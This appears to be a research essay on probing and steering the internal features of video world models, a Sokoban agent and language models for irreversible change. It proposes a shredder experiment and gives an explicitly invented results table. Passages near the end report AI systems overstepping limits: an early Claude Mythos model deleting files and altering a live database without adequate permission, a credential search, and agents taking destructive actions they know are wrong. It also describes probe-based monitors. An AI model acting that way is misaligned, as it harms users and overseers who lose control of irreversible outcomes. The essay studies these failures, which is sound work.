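V-JEPA 2 was trained without direction labels to push it to represent one-way events. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues trained probes on each of its layers to find out which physical quantities the model represents. The large version of the encoder has 24 layers, each of which revises the features from the one before.

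Some of the probes had to separate possible films from impossible ones, such as those in which an object vanishes. Their accuracy was close to chance in the early layers, rose sharply to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the encoder, and declined towards the output. A probe on the last layer alone could therefore underestimate what the encoder represents. The researchers also trained a new predictor on each layer's features, and those trained on the middle layers were best at using surprise to detect impossible events.

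For a closer look, the researchers simulated films of a single ball moving in a straight line. Probes could read its speed, and the size of its acceleration, from the earliest layers. They could read its heading reliably only from about a third of the way through, which is also where probes began to detect shuffled frames. (The paper calls the heading "direction", meaning where the ball is going, not which way the film runs.)

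Reversing a film reverses a ball's heading but leaves its speed and acceleration vector at each moment the same. The acceleration vector doesn't change because acceleration depends on the square of time. A ball that slows down while rolling to the right is accelerating to the left. In the reversed film it rolls to the left and still accelerates to the left, so it speeds up. An encoder can therefore detect slowing, a common visible sign of friction, by comparing acceleration with heading. The simulated balls either kept a constant speed or sped up from rest, so these probes don't show whether V-JEPA 2 makes that comparison. Adding balls that slow down would test it.

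The network spreads heading over many features. Different units respond most strongly to different headings, and together they cover the full circle. To count the independent features, the researchers trained a probe, removed the part of the features it used, and repeated this until new probes failed. About a third of the way through the network, they counted 40 to 50 features for heading and about 20 for telling possible films from impossible ones.

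The features for these two tasks overlapped no more than random sets of the same size would. The researchers conclude that the encoder does not reuse the heading when it represents whether a film is possible. The measurement can't establish this, because a network could compute one quantity from another and store the result in different features.

### Changing the features of V-JEPA 2

Joseph and colleagues also intervened in the encoder, first by blocking the links through which nearby patches of video exchange information, in the layers where heading becomes readable. Blocking links between patches close in time cut accuracy at telling possible films from impossible ones from 78% to 52%, about chance, but left the heading fairly readable (R² fell from 0.97 to 0.83). Blocking a combination of short-range links in space and time made the heading almost unreadable (R² of 0.14), while accuracy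 on the films was still 62%. Recognition of objects in photographs changed little in either case. Judging the films and representing heading therefore both depend on local exchanges of information, but not on exactly the same ones.

In the second intervention, the researchers tried to change the heading the encoder represented. They altered the encoder's features along the directions their probes had found, then measured the heading with a separate probe trained on other films. Before the change, this probe's reading was 83 degrees from the target heading on average. When they used the directions from one to five of the original probes, the error stayed above 50 degrees, and with 20 it fell to 12. Changing a physical quantity in this encoder therefore means changing dozens of features together.

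This shows that different probes find the heading in the same place, but not that the rest of the model uses it, because the researchers checked the result with another probe rather than with V-JEPA 2's predictions or a planner's choices. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) describes related interventions on VideoMAE. A test of consequential change would also need to check what the model does with the altered features.

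### The same motion, possible and impossible

Hidden features and prediction errors can support different conclusions about the same model. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, showed this with films of a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. The sphere then either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. Stopping is possible only on the platform, and continuing to fall is possible only through the gap.

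V-JEPA 2's prediction error was higher for stopping than for falling at both the platform and the gap. If the error measured physical surprise, it would have been higher for stopping at the gap but higher for falling at the platform. A model that predicts that moving things will keep moving, whatever is underneath them, would give the observed result.

The researchers also chose an error threshold on separate films and used it to classify new ones. Accuracy was 81% for the gap and 27% for the platform, averaging 54%. Testing only the gap would have suggested that the model understood support.

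Yet its features contained some information about whether events were possible. On the harder videos of IntPhys 2, a linear probe on them got 58% right, while probes on VideoMAE's features and on simple image statistics got about 50%. Hristov and colleagues conclude that a model can represent physical information even if its prediction error doesn't reliably measure surprise.

Their design can be adapted to irreversibility by keeping a movement the same and changing only whether somebody could undo it.

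### Related probes in agents and language models

No published experiment appears to have trained a probe to separate reversible from irreversible actions in a model's hidden states while keeping everything else equal. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers who study reversibility in language-model agents have mostly tested the agents' behaviour or added rules outside the model.

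*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to probing for consequential change. The researchers trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, a large open language model, to recognise conversations that might lead to significant harm. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the researchers removed those that a simple word-counting classifier could identify from words such as "minor" or "trivial". They tested the probes on quite different text, including medical notes and conversations in which a model uses tools.

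The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the compute. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. The researchers recommend using probes as a first filter.

However, high stakes and irreversibility are different. A question about a medicine can be high-stakes before anyone has taken it, while permanently deleting a spare copy of a holiday photo is irreversible but low-stakes.

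Other probes detect whether an action is correct or allowed. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that probes for mistakes in software tool use also worked on kinds of mistake absent from their training. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) describes probes for whether a planned action is valid and which facts hold in the current state. Validity concerns only the next step, but to recognise an irreversible action, a model has to represent that no later sequence of steps leads back to the earlier state.

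Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, examined irreversible actions more directly. Anthropic's researchers collected cases in which an early version of the model had, without adequate permission, carried out operations that were irreversible or hard to reverse, such as deleting files or changing a live database. They cut off each record just before the action and had the model continue from that point many times while they altered its internal features, a method known as steering.

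Strengthening features for calm and relaxation made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Strengthening features for frustration, or for caution and perfectionism, had the opposite effect. The experiment doesn't show whether any feature represents that an action can't be undone. Testing this would require comparing matched cases where the model could and couldn't reverse the same action.

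### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The best example to follow for the intervention step comes from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays well without being given a world model. They trained linear probes to read where the agent would move next and which way it would next push a box off each square. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board, so the agent had worked out information that was not easy to read from the board.

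The researchers then built levels with a short solution, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probes' directions to the agent's features so that it would represent the long solution instead. At the last layer, this made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of trials and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively. The agent's plans therefore depended on the features that the probes had read.

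An agent could avoid getting boxes stuck by planning only routes that work, without representing that some pushes are irreversible. A further probe could try to read whether each box can still reach a target. A program could generate the labels by trying to solve the level from each position. *PACE* (2026) describes a solver that also detects positions from which no solution exists. The test positions should include boxes that are against a wall but can still reach a target along it, because the h-potential that Rahaman's team trained may have tracked whether boxes touched a wall rather than whether they were stuck.

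### A sheet of paper, a tray and a shredder

The same idea works for video. In a simulated office, a desk has a paper tray at one end and a shredder at the other. A sheet of paper slides left or right and disappears into one of them, and the clip ends before any strips fall out. A robot arm can take the sheet back from the tray but can't restore it once it has been shredded.

The experimenter varies four things independently. The shredder stands on the left or the right, and the sheet slides left or right. A large blind behind the desk either stays up or comes down, and lowering it changes much of the picture but is easy to undo. The sheet is either blank or shows a door code that the arm will need for some later tasks. This gives 16 versions of each scene, and in half of them the sheet ends up in the shredder.

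In this design, the sheet slides left equally often in reversible and irreversible clips, so a probe that detected only the sheet's direction would be right half the time. A probe that detected only the shredder's position would do no better. To beat chance, a probe needs features that relate the sheet's direction to the shredder's position.

The labels come from the simulator. A change counts as irreversible if no sequence of actions can restore the sheet within a set number of steps. Its consequence is the number of tasks that the arm can no longer complete. If three of ten tasks need the door code, shredding the sheet with the code has a consequence of three, and shredding the blank sheet has a consequence of zero. An experimenter can train one probe for irreversibility and another for consequence, and check whether the consequence probe distinguishes these two cases.

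All 16 versions of a scene should go into the same set, either training or test, to avoid the overlap in the cell experiment. The final test should use other kinds of event, such as a ring falling into a dish or down a drain. A probe that had only learned what a shredder looks like would fail there. Another useful test is a wheel that always turns the same way, which a probe for irreversibility should not respond to.

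A control probe has the same design but trains on random labels, with all 16 versions of a scene sharing one label. On new scenes, this probe should be right about half the time. If it does much better, some scenes have probably leaked from the training set into the test set. Training the same kind of probe on raw pixels, and on the features of an untrained network, shows how much of the answer is available without the model's learned features.

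For a language-model agent, the two actions could be moving a file to the recycle bin and erasing it. The final command should use the same words in both cases, and an earlier message should state whether the system keeps deleted files. Otherwise a probe could succeed by recognising the word "permanently".

### Changing the feature and checking the prediction

The last step requires a model that predicts the results of actions, such as V-JEPA 2-AC. After the sheet disappears, the experimenter has the model predict what happens when the arm reaches in. If the sheet went into the tray, the arm should come out holding it.

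The experimenter then repeats the prediction with altered features. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes two ways of doing this in language models. One replaces all the features at a chosen point with those from another run. The other makes the smallest change that gives the probe the desired reading. Here, the experimenter could change the features of a tray clip until the probe reads "irreversible". If the model uses this information, it should predict that the arm comes out empty.

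Random changes of the same size should have much less effect. The altered model should also still predict the arm's position correctly, or the intervention may simply have damaged the model.

A planner provides a second check. Suppose it must clear the desk, the shredder is closer than the tray, and a later task needs the door code. Strengthening the irreversibility feature while the planner evaluates the shredder should make it more likely to choose the tray.

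The experimenter should both strengthen and weaken a feature, each by several amounts. In one case, when Anthropic strengthened a feature for unsafe code, the model more often refused to continue a search for login credentials. Weakening the feature also reduced the search, because the model did its task in ordinary ways instead. A test in only one direction would have missed that both changes reduced the search. In other cases, a moderate increase made a bad action more likely and a larger one made it less likely.

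### Invented results for two probes

In a hypothetical example, a researcher trains one probe on each of two encoders to distinguish irreversible changes from reversible ones. The training data is ordinary footage in which 80% of the irreversible changes are visually large and 80% of the reversible ones are small. On new footage of the same kind, probe A is right 87% of the time and probe B 74%. Both probes seem to have learned something about irreversibility.

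The researcher then tests them on 400 clips, with 100 for each combination of reversibility and visual size.

| Invented result | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Small reversible changes flagged as irreversible | 12% | 10% |
| Small irreversible changes flagged | 84% | 12% |
| Large reversible changes flagged | 16% | 88% |
| Large irreversible changes flagged | 88% | 90% |
| Turning wheels flagged | 9% | 85% |
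| Accuracy on new kinds of event | 78% | 50% |
| Accuracy after training on shuffled labels | 50% | 51% |
| Predictions that change when the probe's feature is altered | 61% | 6% |
| Predictions that change after a random alteration | 5% | 5% |

Probe A classifies 86% of the 400 clips correctly, and probe B 51%. Making a change irreversible raises the share of clips that probe A flags by an average of 72 percentage points, while making it visually larger raises the share by 4. For probe B, the increases are 2 and 78 points. Probe B detects how much the picture changes, and it did fairly well on ordinary footage because irreversible changes there were usually large.

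The second encoder may still contain information about irreversibility. The footage gave probe B an easier cue, visual size, which it may have learned instead. The researcher should train another probe on clips in which visual size and reversibility are unrelated. If that probe also scores about 50%, this kind of probe can't decode irreversibility from the encoder.

Probe A passes every part of the test. Its feature carries over to new kinds of event, and altering it changes the model's predictions far more often than a random alteration does. If altering the feature had changed only 6% of the predictions, Probe A would still detect irreversible changes accurately, but there would be no evidence that the model used the feature.

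### Why a model may not use a readable feature

Training a probe shows that information is present, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) points out, but not that it causes the model's behaviour. A small example shows how the two can separate. Suppose a layer contains two numbers, m for the amount of motion and r for irreversibility, and the next layer computes

output = 3m + 0 × r

A probe can read r perfectly, but changing r has no effect on the output. Similarly, the encoders in the video-language models registered the direction of a clip, but the models' answers did not reflect it.

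Interventions can also mislead. If irreversible changes in the training footage usually involve more motion, the probe may learn a direction that mixes the two, such as 0.6 of m and 0.8 of r. Moving the features one unit in that direction raises m by 0.6 and the output by 1.8. The model then appears to use r, although only the change in m affected the output. Swapping features between clips with the same motion avoids this mistake because only r changes.

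Features that a probe can read may also differ in how much they affect behaviour. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) probed a similar agent for its future actions and several features of the board. Altering the future directions of boxes had the strongest effect on what the agent did. For the encoders that Alrasheed and colleagues compared, sensitivity to reversal is only known to correlate with success at planning, since nobody altered that sensitivity to see whether planning changed.

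A model may use information about irreversibility to make predictions but ignore it when choosing an action. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li et al., 2025) found a similar gap in language-model agents. The agents were right more than 98% of the time when asked directly whether an action was dangerous, but they avoided the risky action in fewer than 26% of the tests when carrying out tasks themselves. Anthropic reports that a newer model, Mythos 5, still sometimes takes destructive actions while its internal features indicate awareness that the actions are transgressive.

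The shredder test can separate these cases. A planner whose only goal is a clear desk has no reason to save the sheet, even if it correctly predicts that the arm can't recover it. If the planner also has to open the door later and still shreds the sheet with the door code, either its prediction is wrong or the prediction doesn't affect its choice. Checking what the world model predicts when the arm reaches into the shredder would show which.
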